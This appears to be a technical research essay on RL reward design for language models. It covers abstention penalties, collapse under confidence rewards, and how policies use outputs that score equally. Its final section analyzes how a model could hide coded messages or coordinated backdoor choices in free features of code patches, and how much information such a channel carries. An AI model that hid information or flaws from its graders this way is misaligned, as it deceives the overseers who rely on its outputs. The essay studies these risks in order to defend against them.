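Very large penalties are dangerous if the grader also rejects some correct answers. If it rejects a share f of them, an answer that is certainly correct earns only 1 − f(1 + λ) on average. At λ = 39, an f of 2.5% reduces this to zero, and the policy does best by declining everything.

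In the running example, suppose the policy can estimate a patch's risk of a flaw from its topic. At λ = 20, training with a perfect grader then leads it to decline the 30 encryption and login patches (27% flawed) and submit the other 70 (2.9% flawed), for a total of +28. The result holds as long as the grader catches more than about 18% of the flaws. Below that, submitting the 30 risky patches also earns positive expected reward, so the policy submits all 100 and the total falls back to −110.

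The grader in the original example catches none of the flaws, so every patch earns +1, and no reward for declining can fix this. The policy will submit everything if that reward is below 1 and decline everything if it is above 1. The detection rate has to rise, for example through audits.

An average detection rate can hide this problem. A grader that catches half of all errors may catch every crash and no security holes. The reward then makes the policy cautious about crashes but not about security. Graders for factual questions have blind spots too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that language-model graders may occasionally score an incorrect bluff as correct.

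Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested what happens when one verdict is always rewarded. They showed models a short program and asked whether it was correct. The verdict "buggy" earned r if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed. The verdict "correct" earned a smaller amount b on every program, as if the tests had missed the bug. If p is the model's initial chance of finding a failing input, reporting a bug should earn more on average than answering "correct" when p · r > b.

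When p · r was 0.95 times b, two code models that had initially recognized about 65% of the buggy programs ended at 0% and 3%. At twice b, they ended at 74% and 66%. At three times b, they recognized even more bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. So a trainer can reward bug reports too much as well as too little. Each result comes from a single run.

### How training can silence a capable model

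A rational policy under a perfect grader would answer whenever p is above λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, and the KL penalty, show that gradient training can instead lead to a policy that declines nearly everything. Let P be the probability that the policy answers a question, v = ln(P/(1 − P)) its log odds, and m = (1 + λ)p − λ the expected reward for answering. The collapse works as follows:

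1. The push from the reward fades. The average reward on a question is P · m, and its slope in v is P(1 − P) · m. A policy that rarely answers rarely finds out what an answer would have earned.
2. The pull of the KL penalty fades with it. With weight β and initial log odds v₀, this pull is β · P(1 − P) · (v₀ − v). The distance v₀ − v grows slowly as the policy answers less, but P(1 − P) shrinks much faster.
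3. Bad questions drag down good ones. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and λ is 4.5. Answering earns +0.45 on the good questions and −3.4 on the bad ones, or about −1.5 on average. If training could adjust v separately for each question, the policy would keep answering the good ones. Because the questions share parameters, training lowers the policy's general tendency to answer.
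4. The average reward rises anyway. When P is small, v falls at a rate of about P · |m|, with m now averaged over the questions, so P falls at a rate of about P² · |m|. It therefore shrinks roughly like 1/t, where t is training time. The average reward climbs from below zero toward zero at the same pace, which looks like progress.

The table shows how little force remains on one of the good questions, where both forces favor answering. It assumes the policy initially answered 88% of the time and β is 0.01.

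| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.0050 |
| 1% | 0.0045 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01% | 0.000045 | 0.000011 |

In a simulation with these two kinds of questions, the best policy would have answered 47% of them, and the trained policy answered none.

The collapse occurs only if answering every question loses reward on average. Jha and colleagues' results on multiple-choice medical questions are consistent with this. Granite-3.3-2B was right 46.8% of the time, just below the 50% threshold for λ = 1, and after training it declined 78% of the questions. Qwen3-4B was right 67.5% of the time and declined 16%. With a reward of 0.3 for declining, Granite declined every question and Qwen declined 41%. The test set had only about 100 questions, though.

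Training does not always teach a model to decline every question, even when its answers initially lose reward on average. Without retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama model initially gave more wrong answers than correct ones on CRAG, but it still answered 55% of the questions after training.

### Why every penalty can turn into 1

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose declining earns 0, the policy declines in all but one of G outputs, and the single answer earns r. The group mean is r/G and the standard deviation is |r| · √(G − 1)/G. The answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the size of r. In a group of eight, a correct answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65, whether the penalty is 1, 9 or 100.

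The average push is then proportional to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the threshold becomes 50%. At λ = 9, training should discourage every answer with less than a 90% chance of being right. But once the policy answers less than about once per group, training encourages answers with a 60% chance. When the policy answers more often, the penalty discourages these answers again, so the group size largely determines how often the policy answers such questions.

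*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) aimed to train a single model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt, which an earlier method had failed to achieve. The researchers found that the penalty's size has no effect in any group with only two distinct rewards, and that most groups in training had one or two. They removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep them from dominating training. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

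### The collapse in real models

Removing the division does not prevent the collapse. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B without it, on a mixture of trivia questions that the model usually got right and others that it usually got wrong. On 500 other questions that it usually got right, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to 0.8% or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

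A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty on them. The median stayed at 100%, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. At the end of the main runs, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty were both practically zero.

A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed by step 10. It stayed silent for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, but this result comes from only one run. The experimental setup also made collapse more likely, because answering every question in the mixture earned no net reward and the first word of each output had to be either an answer or a refusal.

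Bottman and Oblomkov found a less sudden version on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was initially right 70.1% of the time when it answered. Answering and declining therefore pay equally at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained it with penalties on either side of this value:

| Penalty as a multiple of 2.34 | Share of problems declined after training |
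|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 0.8 | 3% |
| 1.25 | 6% |
| 4 | 99% or more in two runs |

At 1.25 times the break-even penalty, the initial model should have declined, but it still answered 94% of the problems. Answering is worthwhile at this penalty only if accuracy is above about 75%, and training raised the model's accuracy past that within 40 steps, while the model was still answering some problems. At four times the break-even penalty, the threshold was 90%, but accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other. The model ended up declining even problems it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

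The outcome therefore depends on whether the model improves before it stops attempting answers. This may also explain what Mohamadi and colleagues found on logic puzzles. At λ = 10, their model briefly declined 97% of the easy puzzles but later declined only 10%, while at λ = 20 it ended up declining everything.

One remedy is to start with a mild penalty and increase it once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a similar schedule on logic problems, where it worked better than harsh scoring from the start, but they did not test it on declining.

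### Reporting confidence instead of declining

Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline from training. The policy must answer every question and also report c, its probability of being right. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)².

The squared term is the Brier score, a "proper" scoring rule, under which an honest report gets the highest reward on average. If the true probability is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². Its slope in c is 2(c − p), which is zero only at c = p. At p = 0.7, the expected error is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a claim of certainty. The slope is also large when c is far below p, so training can correct a model that has become too cautious.

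The term with α rewards correctness. The average Brier penalty for an honest report is p(1 − p), which is zero for an answer that is certainly wrong. With the Brier score alone, a model that is right 40% of the time could therefore increase its reward by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0. If α is above 1, making an answer more likely to be correct always increases the expected reward.

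*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that this kind of failure can happen in practice. It combined a reward for correctness with a score for the model's reported confidence. Under a logarithmic score, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence on nearly every task. Its confidence was almost perfectly accurate even though none of its answers were right. When the Brier score was used instead, 34.4% of its answers were correct.

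After training, the deployer shows only the answers with c above λ/(1 + λ), and can change λ without retraining. On the question mixture that had made the 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering, this method raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of the questions with 94% accuracy. However, Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal activations and did not test confidence stated in words.

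He et al. compared their model with one trained directly to report its confidence. The model trained to report confidence did better at 4 billion parameters on a score that combines accuracy with willingness to answer, but their own model did better at 30 billion.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain from training Qwen3-14B to decline. They did better by leaving the model unchanged and training a separate selector to judge its answers. Compared with a filter based on the original model's confidence, the selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%.

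### Confidence in errors that nobody detects

A model trained to report its confidence learns to predict the grader's verdict, which can differ from the truth. If the grader catches a share d of errors, it accepts an answer that is correct with probability p with probability 1 − d(1 − p), and training under the Brier score moves the reported confidence toward that number. At d = 0, the reported confidence approaches 100% for every answer. In the running example, all 100 patches would then pass on reported confidence, and the batch would still be worth −110.

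If d is known and above zero, raising the deployment threshold can correct for the flaws the grader misses. Suppose the grader catches a tenth of the flaws in every kind of patch. The reports then approach 97.3% for the 30 risky patches and 99.7% for the other 70. All 100 clear the usual threshold of 95.2%, but only the 70 safer patches clear a corrected threshold of 1 − 0.1/21, or about 99.5%, which makes the batch worth +28. They clear it by only 0.2 percentage points, so a small error in their reports or in the estimate of d could change the result.

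At d = 0, the trainer can only train the reports on tasks with trustworthy answers and hope that they carry over to other tasks. This can easily fail. Terven and colleagues trained a selector on one set of short factual questions, and on another set it scored worse than it would have by declining every question.

Bottman and Oblomkov found more encouraging evidence in a model's internal activations. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a simple classifier to the activations on logic problems with known answers, which asked whether a statement followed from given rules. Training then taught the model to claim that nearly every statement followed. Given one statement that followed and one that did not, the unchanged classifier still ranked the one that followed higher 92% to 99% of the time. A similar classifier might detect security flaws that the reward has taught a policy to ignore,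 but fitting it would require a set of patches whose flaws are already known.

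## Does rewarding the model's most confident outputs favor the good ones?

When no grader can judge an output, a trainer can still measure how confident the policy was in it. Several training methods use this confidence as the reward, because models tend to be more consistent when they are right. This often improves performance on math for a while. But the reward reinforces whatever the policy already tends to write, so while it can remove occasional flaws, it can also make frequent ones more common.

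### Three ways to reward confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability p_j to every token j in its vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities is

H = −Σ p_j · ln p_j,

which is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Three common rewards measure confidence in different ways:

- Negative entropy is minus the average of H over all the tokens in the output.
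- Majority vote is 1 if the output's final answer is the most common one in a group of samples for the same prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- Self-certainty is the average over the output's tokens of −(1/V) · Σ ln(V · p_j), where V is the size of the vocabulary. This is the KL divergence between uniform probabilities and the model's own.

Entropy and self-certainty can rank the confidence of two predictions differently. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. Probabilities of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of 0.59 and a self-certainty of 0.90. Probabilities of 49%, 49%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.79 and a self-certainty of 1.27. The entropy reward is higher for the first set because one token is much more likely than the rest, while self-certainty is higher for the second because two tokens have probabilities of just 1%.

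None of these rewards requires a known correct answer, but majority voting requires answers that a program can compare, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays or patches.

### Results in mathematics and science

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with GRPO and compared different rewards. In the table, GSM8K and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and the other two are programming tests.

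| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Both confidence rewards worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and self-certainty worked best in programming. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded low entropy instead, training collapsed.

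Training a model on its own majority votes can also raise its accuracy above that of its initial majority answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result for TTRL, an early method that trains on majority votes. The most common of 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems before training and 85.2% afterwards.

Results on science questions are weaker. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with majority votes. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 68.0% to 76.3%, but its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose only from 32.2% to 33.6%. Training with correct answers instead of majority votes raised the scores to 85.0% and 38.7%.

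Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several models directly on science questions as well as on mathematics. Majority voting helped only models with extra mathematical pretraining, and training on self-certainty eventually collapsed in every setting. This conflicts with what Zhao and colleagues claim, that self-certainty resists exploitation as long as the scorer changes along with the policy. Zhao and colleagues used a KL penalty five times as strong, which may have delayed a collapse.

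### Why wrong votes can do little damage

If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all different, the most common answer is usually right. But training can improve a model even on questions where the most common answer is wrong. Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at a whole batch of questions.

Each question in a batch pushes the model's parameters in some direction. Suppose there are B pushes with typical length s, and their average alignment is ρ (zero for unrelated directions, one for identical pushes). The length L of their sum is then given by

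L² = B · s² · (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

With 256 questions, unrelated pushes add up to only 16 times the size of a single push, but an average alignment of 0.02 raises the total to about 40 times. In Qwen3-4B-Base, pushes from correct answers had an average alignment of up to about 0.02. Errors from wrong majorities were about as unrelated as pushes from random rewards, so they largely canceled out.

Wilson and colleagues then tested whether the pattern of errors matters more than their number. They started with correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of them, either at random or for the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses. The table shows the cosine between the average update from these flipped rewards and the average update from correct rewards. A value of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, although sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

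| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Random flips left the update's direction intact, but the same number of flips chosen by length removed nearly all of its alignment with the correct direction. With more flips chosen by length, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

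Because errors cancel, progress on some questions can correct the majority answer on others. On the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on the majority votes for other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change.

Rewards based on correct answers still gave a better final result than rewards based on votes. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with rewards based on votes and to 84.5% with rewards based on correct answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that errors from different steps had a small shared component, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their runs were too short to show how this would affect longer training.

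### How agreement turns into collapse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove what majority voting does to a single question over many updates. Let p be the policy's probability of giving the majority answer, and β the weight of a KL penalty measured from the current policy. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has

p_new/(1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p).

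At β = 1, the majority answer's probability p rises from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%, and reaches 99% after five rounds. Real updates go only part of the way each time. But if the majority answer stays the same and every update makes it more likely, p still converges to 100%, even if the answer is wrong.

A KL penalty measured from the original model would stop this process at the value reached in the first round. With the weight of 0.001 that Rahman and colleagues used, that value is already nearly 100%.

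Experiments on single problems fit the theorem. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with an entropy-based reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its initial answer, right or wrong. On about 17,000 problems, a majority-vote reward at first matched training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They tuned the settings for five confidence rewards, but nearly all runs eventually got worse, and even runs with the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

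The form of the collapse depends on the reward. Rewarding low average entropy per token led to repetition, because predictable filler lowers the average. Adding 100 repeated tokens with almost no entropy to a 100-token answer nearly halves its average entropy. Rewarding the probability of the whole output made answers too short, since each extra token usually lowers that probability. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty rewards declined more slowly.

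In an extreme case, Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions by rewarding answers that matched the majority vote. Its scores improved for a while but collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, the model answered 0 whatever the question. Its reasoning contained the correct answer to a question about a sugar solution (68.4 g) and to one about a moment of inertia (τ₀/k), but its final answer to both was 0. Since all the samples agreed, they all earned full reward and had an advantage of zero.

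When a model uses the same parameters for all questions, training can reinforce a single answer that wins the majority vote on every question. The theorem does not cover this outcome, because it assumes that each question keeps its original majority answer.

### What prevents collapse

Measuring confidence with a frozen copy of the original model does not fix the problem. When Zhao and colleagues tried it, the policy learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, and accuracy collapsed around step 100.

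Majority voting works better with fewer training problems. He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but runs with 512 or more collapsed. The model even improved on two other mathematics tests when it trained on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong. They suggest that a small training set changes the policy too little to damage its general abilities. Majority voting is therefore better suited to adapting a model to a small set of problems than to long training runs.

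Better preparation also helps. Rahman and colleagues got majority voting to work with Llama-3.2-3B by first training the model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on examples of step-by-step reasoning. Majority voting did not work when the examples contained only the final solutions.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) studies a bonus for rare answers. The trainer adds c · ln(G/N) to an output's reward, where G is the number of samples in the group and N is the number that gave the same answer. If seven of eight samples agree, each of the seven earns 1 + c · ln(8/7), and the eighth earns c · ln 8. The eighth earns more if c is above 1/ln 7, or about 0.51. When all but one of G samples agree, the threshold is 1/ln(G − 1).

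The threshold rises if the trainer adds the bonus after GRPO has divided by the standard deviation. In this group the standard deviation of the votes is 0.33, so the division triples the reward for agreement but leaves the bonus unchanged. c then has to be above about 1.55 to reverse a collapse.

Hwang and Hwang tested c = 0.6 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems, half of which began with a wrong leading answer. Without the bonus, 66% to 79% of the problems they could assess had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. With the bonus added before the division, at most 2% had. Adding it after the division left the rate at 62% to 77%. The bonus had a cost, though:

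| | Untrained | Majority vote | Majority vote with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| At least one of 32 answers is right | not given | 56.1% | 71.0% |
| The answer a separate reward model picks from 32 is right | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but eliminated almost all of the improvement in single answers. When a separate model chose among 32 answers, the untrained policy did best.

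A bonus that treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority answer on a question that shares no parameters with other questions. For the right answer to overtake it, the two must first become equally likely. From then on, training on the bonus changes both probabilities in the same way, so they stay equal. A correction has to come from other questions or from information about which answer is right.

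Yu and colleagues' method, RESTRAIN, changes majority voting in three ways:

1. It treats every answer in the group as possibly correct and generally gives common answers more weight.
2. If no answer gets at least three of the 16 votes, it lowers the advantage of every output in the group.
3. It gives less weight to questions on which the original model's answers varied widely.

They tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base. The table shows average scores on six mathematics and science tests.

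| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| Majority vote | 42.2% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% |
| RESTRAIN without the first change | 37.5% |
| RESTRAIN without the second change | 42.1% |
| RESTRAIN without the third change | 47.7% |
| Correct answers | 51.4% |

RESTRAIN came within half a point of training on correct answers and stayed stable in a comparison where majority voting collapsed after 50 steps. But a larger penalty lowered accuracy, as did requiring five or eight votes.

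### When the flaw is a habit

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the correct answers to the tasks, so they could measure whether training had worked. To use majority voting on patches, a trainer would first have to group them by approach, because two patches rarely match word for word. All patches in a group would then earn the same reward, including any with a flaw that the grouping misses.

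Suppose the 100 patches in the running example are attempts at ten bugs, with ten patches for each. Also suppose that training works as in the theorem, so that the policy ends up using only the most common approach to each bug. The bad share starts at 10% in each of these cases, but the results are very different:

| Where the ten flaws are | Flawed patches in the next 100 | Value |
|---|---|---|
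| One stray mistake per bug, while the nine good patches share an approach | 0 | +100 |
| The same flaw in all ten patches for one bug | 10 | −110 |
| Four, three and three patches for three bugs, where the flawed ones share an approach and the good ones vary | 30 | −530 |

In the first case, the mistakes are scattered, so they never win a vote and training removes them. In the second, the flaw wins every vote on one bug, and the policy continues to write it. In the third, the flawed approach wins all three votes even though most of the patches are good, assuming no good approach to those three bugs appears more than twice. This could happen if a model had learned one insecure pattern from many tutorials but could also write several secure alternatives. A model that preferred harmful outputs for any other reason would also produce them consistently, and the reward would strengthen that preference.

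Negative entropy and self-certainty can distinguish patches that look the same to the grader, because they depend on the policy's own probabilities. But if the policy is more confident when it generates the insecure version, that version gets a higher reward.

Errors may also fail to cancel out, because a flaw that recurs across many tasks pushes the parameters in a shared direction, much as the flips by length do. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail where many questions share a misconception, just as an ensemble fails when all its reward models share a mistake. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to such errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

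The remedies for collapse don't distinguish harmful outputs from good ones. A bonus for rare answers raises the reward for rare flawed patches as well as rare good ones. RESTRAIN would penalize 16 sound patches if each used a different approach, but it would reward 16 patches with the same flaw.

Results on reasoning benchmarks suggest that wrong answers to math problems often differ from one another, but security flaws may follow a different pattern. These results therefore do not settle whether rewarding confidence reduces hidden harm.

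Before using such a reward, a trainer could have an expert check whether the policy's most common patches are safer than its unusual ones. Low entropy might still help limit how a policy can misuse free choices, but it doesn't make the output the policy settles on good.

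## When many outputs score the same, should the choice among them be fixed or random?

Rewarding confidence makes the policy settle on whichever output it already favors. When several outputs score the same, the trainer can instead specify how the policy chooses among them. Choosing by a fixed rule or uniformly at random can stop the policy from hiding information in its choices, but neither method makes harmful outputs rare. Researchers have therefore also proposed keeping the policy's choices close to those of people or of a better model.

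### The exploitable search problem

A free choice is a feature of an output that can vary without changing the grader's score. In a patch, this might be the variable names, the order of the functions or the library that handles passwords. In *Unexploitable search*, Pfau and Irving (2025) consider a model that earns nearly the highest reward on every task while using its free choices for some other goal. They call this the exploitable search problem. Even when no single output does much damage, the effects can build up over many tasks. For example, each patch could make a later attack slightly easier, or contain part of a coded message.

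Pfau and Irving describe the hidden goal in two ways. It can be a secret reward function that the model optimizes alongside the visible one, or it can be communication, where the model encodes extra information z in its output y for task x. They argue that, roughly, a model that cannot communicate through its free choices will also struggle to optimize a secret reward. This is not true of every secret reward. For example, a model that uses the same insecure library in every patch communicates nothing, but it still does harm each time.

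The post's main example is a model that gives sound advice about experiments but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in the comments that this is ordinary underperformance. If people can recognize the missing point once they see it, advice that includes it should win a side-by-side comparison, so the two answers would not score the same. Greenblatt's central case is an output that does well on everything people can check but also does something subtly harmful, such as adding a security hole. A co-author of the post replied that the original example can still apply when a good explanation of the problem is hard to find, or when the harm is spread over many steps and no reviewer sees all of them together.

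There is some evidence that high scores leave room for such behavior. In *Diffuse AI Control on Fuzzy Tasks*, Terekhov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2026) found that a weak grader could give near-top scores to research proposals that a better-informed judge rated as poor.

### How much a free choice can hide

The amount of hidden information in an output has an exact formula. For someone who knows the task x but not the secret z, the output y reveals on average

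I(z; y | x) = H(y | x) − H(y | x, z)

bits about z. The first term is the entropy of the output as this outsider sees it. The second is the entropy that remains once z is known. Suppose a patch contains ten free yes-or-no choices:

| How the ten choices are made | H(y given x) | H(y given x and z) | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted rule fixes them | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The policy sets them according to z | 10 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
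| Ten fair coins decide them | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |

At 10 bits per patch, 100 patches could carry 1,000 bits, enough for three 256-bit encryption keys. A fixed rule and a fair coin both reduce this to zero, because the choices no longer depend on z.

The hidden information cannot exceed the first term, so making the choices more predictable to an outsider limits how much can leak. If each of the ten choices goes the same way 90% of the time, the output can carry at most 4.7 bits of hidden information.

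However, the entropy that a trainer normally measures is closer to the second term, because it is calculated from the policy's probabilities, which already depend on everything in the policy's context. If the context contains a password, the policy can encode it in variable names and still have zero measured entropy. A reward for low entropy therefore doesn't close the channel. Closing it requires fixing the choices by a rule that ignores z.

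The policy's probabilities are better evidence of whether its choices are random than the outputs alone, since a well-encrypted message looks like a series of coin flips. If the probabilities are near 50% for each choice, whatever the context, the choices are random. If they are near 0% or 100% but the choices vary between contexts, something in the context is determining them.

### The case for fixing the choices

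Some free choices are easy to fix. After the policy has finished, a formatting program can standardize spacing, rename variables and sort the imports. This removes any message hidden in those features and requires no further training. A company can also require one approved library for passwords, although that may be the wrong library for some tasks.

Fixing choices also makes outputs easier to check. In the running example, suppose all 100 patches follow one template, which has a 10% chance of containing a security flaw. The patches are then either all good, worth +100, or all flawed, worth −2,000. The expected value is the same as before:

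0.9 · 100 − 0.1 · 2,000 = −110.

But one audit now covers the whole set. The trainer can check the template for 0.5 and discard the batch if the template is flawed, which is worth 90 − 0.5 = 89.5 on average. If ten separate flaws were scattered over the 100 patches, the trainer would have to audit every patch to remove them all, which would leave 90 − 50 = 40.

The advantage disappears if the flaws are outside the template. A rule that fixes only layout and names lets the encryption code vary, so auditing one patch reveals little about the other 99. Skipping the audit is also riskier, because the trainer now has a one-in-ten chance of losing 2,000 points, even though the expected loss is unchanged.

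The risk also depends on who writes the rule. If the policy chooses the template and has learned to favor insecure code, the chance of a flaw could be far above 10%. A flawed template would put the same hole in every patch, even though the choice carries no hidden information.

### The case for leaving them to chance

Suppose the grader gives two outputs the same score, and an adversary who knows the policy decides which of them is harmful. If the policy always writes the first, the adversary makes that one harmful, and every output is bad. If the policy writes the first with probability p, the adversary can make the more likely one harmful, so the average share of good outputs may be as low as the smaller of p and 1 − p. That minimum is highest at p = 50%, so choosing by a fair coin ensures that half of the outputs are good on average.

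The coin flip is a small example of choosing the policy with the best worst case, but its guarantee is weak when flaws do a lot of harm. In the running example, the coin flip is worth −9.5 per patch, while writing nothing is worth 0.

Randomness helps much more when the harm depends on many choices fitting together. Suppose a backdoor works only if ten patches in different parts of a program each use a particular one of two variants. If a fair coin decides each patch, that combination comes up once in 1,024 attempts on average. If the backdoor needs 20 patches, the chance is about one in a million. A policy that makes these choices itself could produce the combination every time.

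How much random choice helps depends on how the harm accumulates. Choosing at random can disrupt a plan that needs coordination across tasks, but flaws that are each harmful on their own will still be as common as they are among the outputs being sampled.

### What the entropy theorems guarantee

Trainers can encourage random choices by adding the policy's entropy to its reward, a method known as maximum entropy reinforcement learning. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, prove that this is equivalent to preparing for a worst-case reward function. For a single output, the theorem is

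E_π[r(y)] + H(π) = minimum over q of E_π[r(y) − ln q(y)],

where q can be any probability distribution over outputs. The proof is short. The average of −ln q(y) under the policy equals H(π) + KL(π ‖ q), and the KL term is never negative. The adversary therefore does best by setting q = π, which leaves exactly the entropy.

Their example has two actions with rewards 2 and 1. Always choosing the first gives a worst-case reward of 2. Choosing each half the time gives a worst case of 1.5 + 0.69 = 2.19. The best policy chooses the first about 73% of the time, with a worst case of 2.31. At that point the adversary's rewards for the two actions are equal, so changing the policy gains nothing.

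Every one of these worst cases is at least as high as the original average reward because a probability is never above 1, so −ln q(y) is never below zero. The adversary can raise rewards unevenly, with smaller increases for the outputs the policy favors, but it cannot lower any reward. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* that an entropy bonus therefore protects only against increases in reward. It does not protect against a hidden flaw that turns a reward of +1 into −20.

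They get a more useful set by analyzing a KL penalty toward a reference policy π₀. If the penalty has weight β and the adversary cuts the reward of output y by Δ(y), the allowed cuts satisfy

Σ π₀(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1.

A negative Δ is an increase in reward. With a uniform reference, the penalty trains the same policy as an entropy bonus, but the guarantee now covers some reductions too. Take two outputs with equal reference probability and β = 1. The adversary can cut one reward by 0.5 only by raising the other by at least 1.05, and any cut must be smaller than ln 2 (about 0.69). A larger β allows larger cuts.

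Since exp(t) is always at least 1 + t, the constraint implies that the average cut under the reference policy cannot be above zero, so any reductions must be balanced by increases elsewhere. In the running example, each of the 100 accepted patches appears to be worth +1, but the true value is 21 points lower for ten of them and the same for the other 90. If the reference policy writes all 100 equally often, the average cut is 2.1, and no penalty weight brings this case into the set. The theorem can cover it only if the trainer first subtracts at least 2.1 points from the guarantee. That leaves at most −1.1 per patch, which is the batch's average true value.

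The sets therefore exclude graders that are too generous on average, as the grader for an unclear class usually is. The theorems are better suited to graders that err moderately in both directions.

Variety does help with that kind of disturbance. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then added an obstacle. A policy trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes and often got around the obstacle, while an ordinary policy always took the same route and almost always hit it. In another task, the robot had to put a peg in a hole, and the researchers searched for the small shift in the hole's position that hurt performance most. Both policies coped with tiny shifts, but at 1.5 or 2 centimeters only the policy trained with the bonus still succeeded. The bonus had to be fairly large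 to give this protection. Random choice helped in both tests only because some of the learned routes still worked after the change.

### Why a plain entropy bonus falls short

Pfau and Irving agree that the ideal maximum-entropy policy would solve much of their problem. They mention GFlowNets, a family of training methods that ideally produce a policy that samples each solution in proportion to its reward. Such a policy leaves no room for hidden information, because each solution's reward alone determines how often the policy writes it.

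They see two obstacles in practice. The first is that the ideal policy is probably intractable to find for most tasks, so proofs about it establish little about the policy that training produces. Even measuring how close training came is hard. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, a research agenda, lists this as an open problem for GFlowNets, because it is hard to sample from the ideal distribution for comparison.

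The second obstacle is that a policy can gain entropy from choices that don't matter. Suppose a patch has 20 variables, each with eight equally suitable names, and one choice between a secure and an insecure library. Varying the names can add up to 20 · 3 = 60 bits of entropy, while varying the library can add only one. A policy can therefore get 60 of the 61 available bits by picking names at random while using the insecure library every time.

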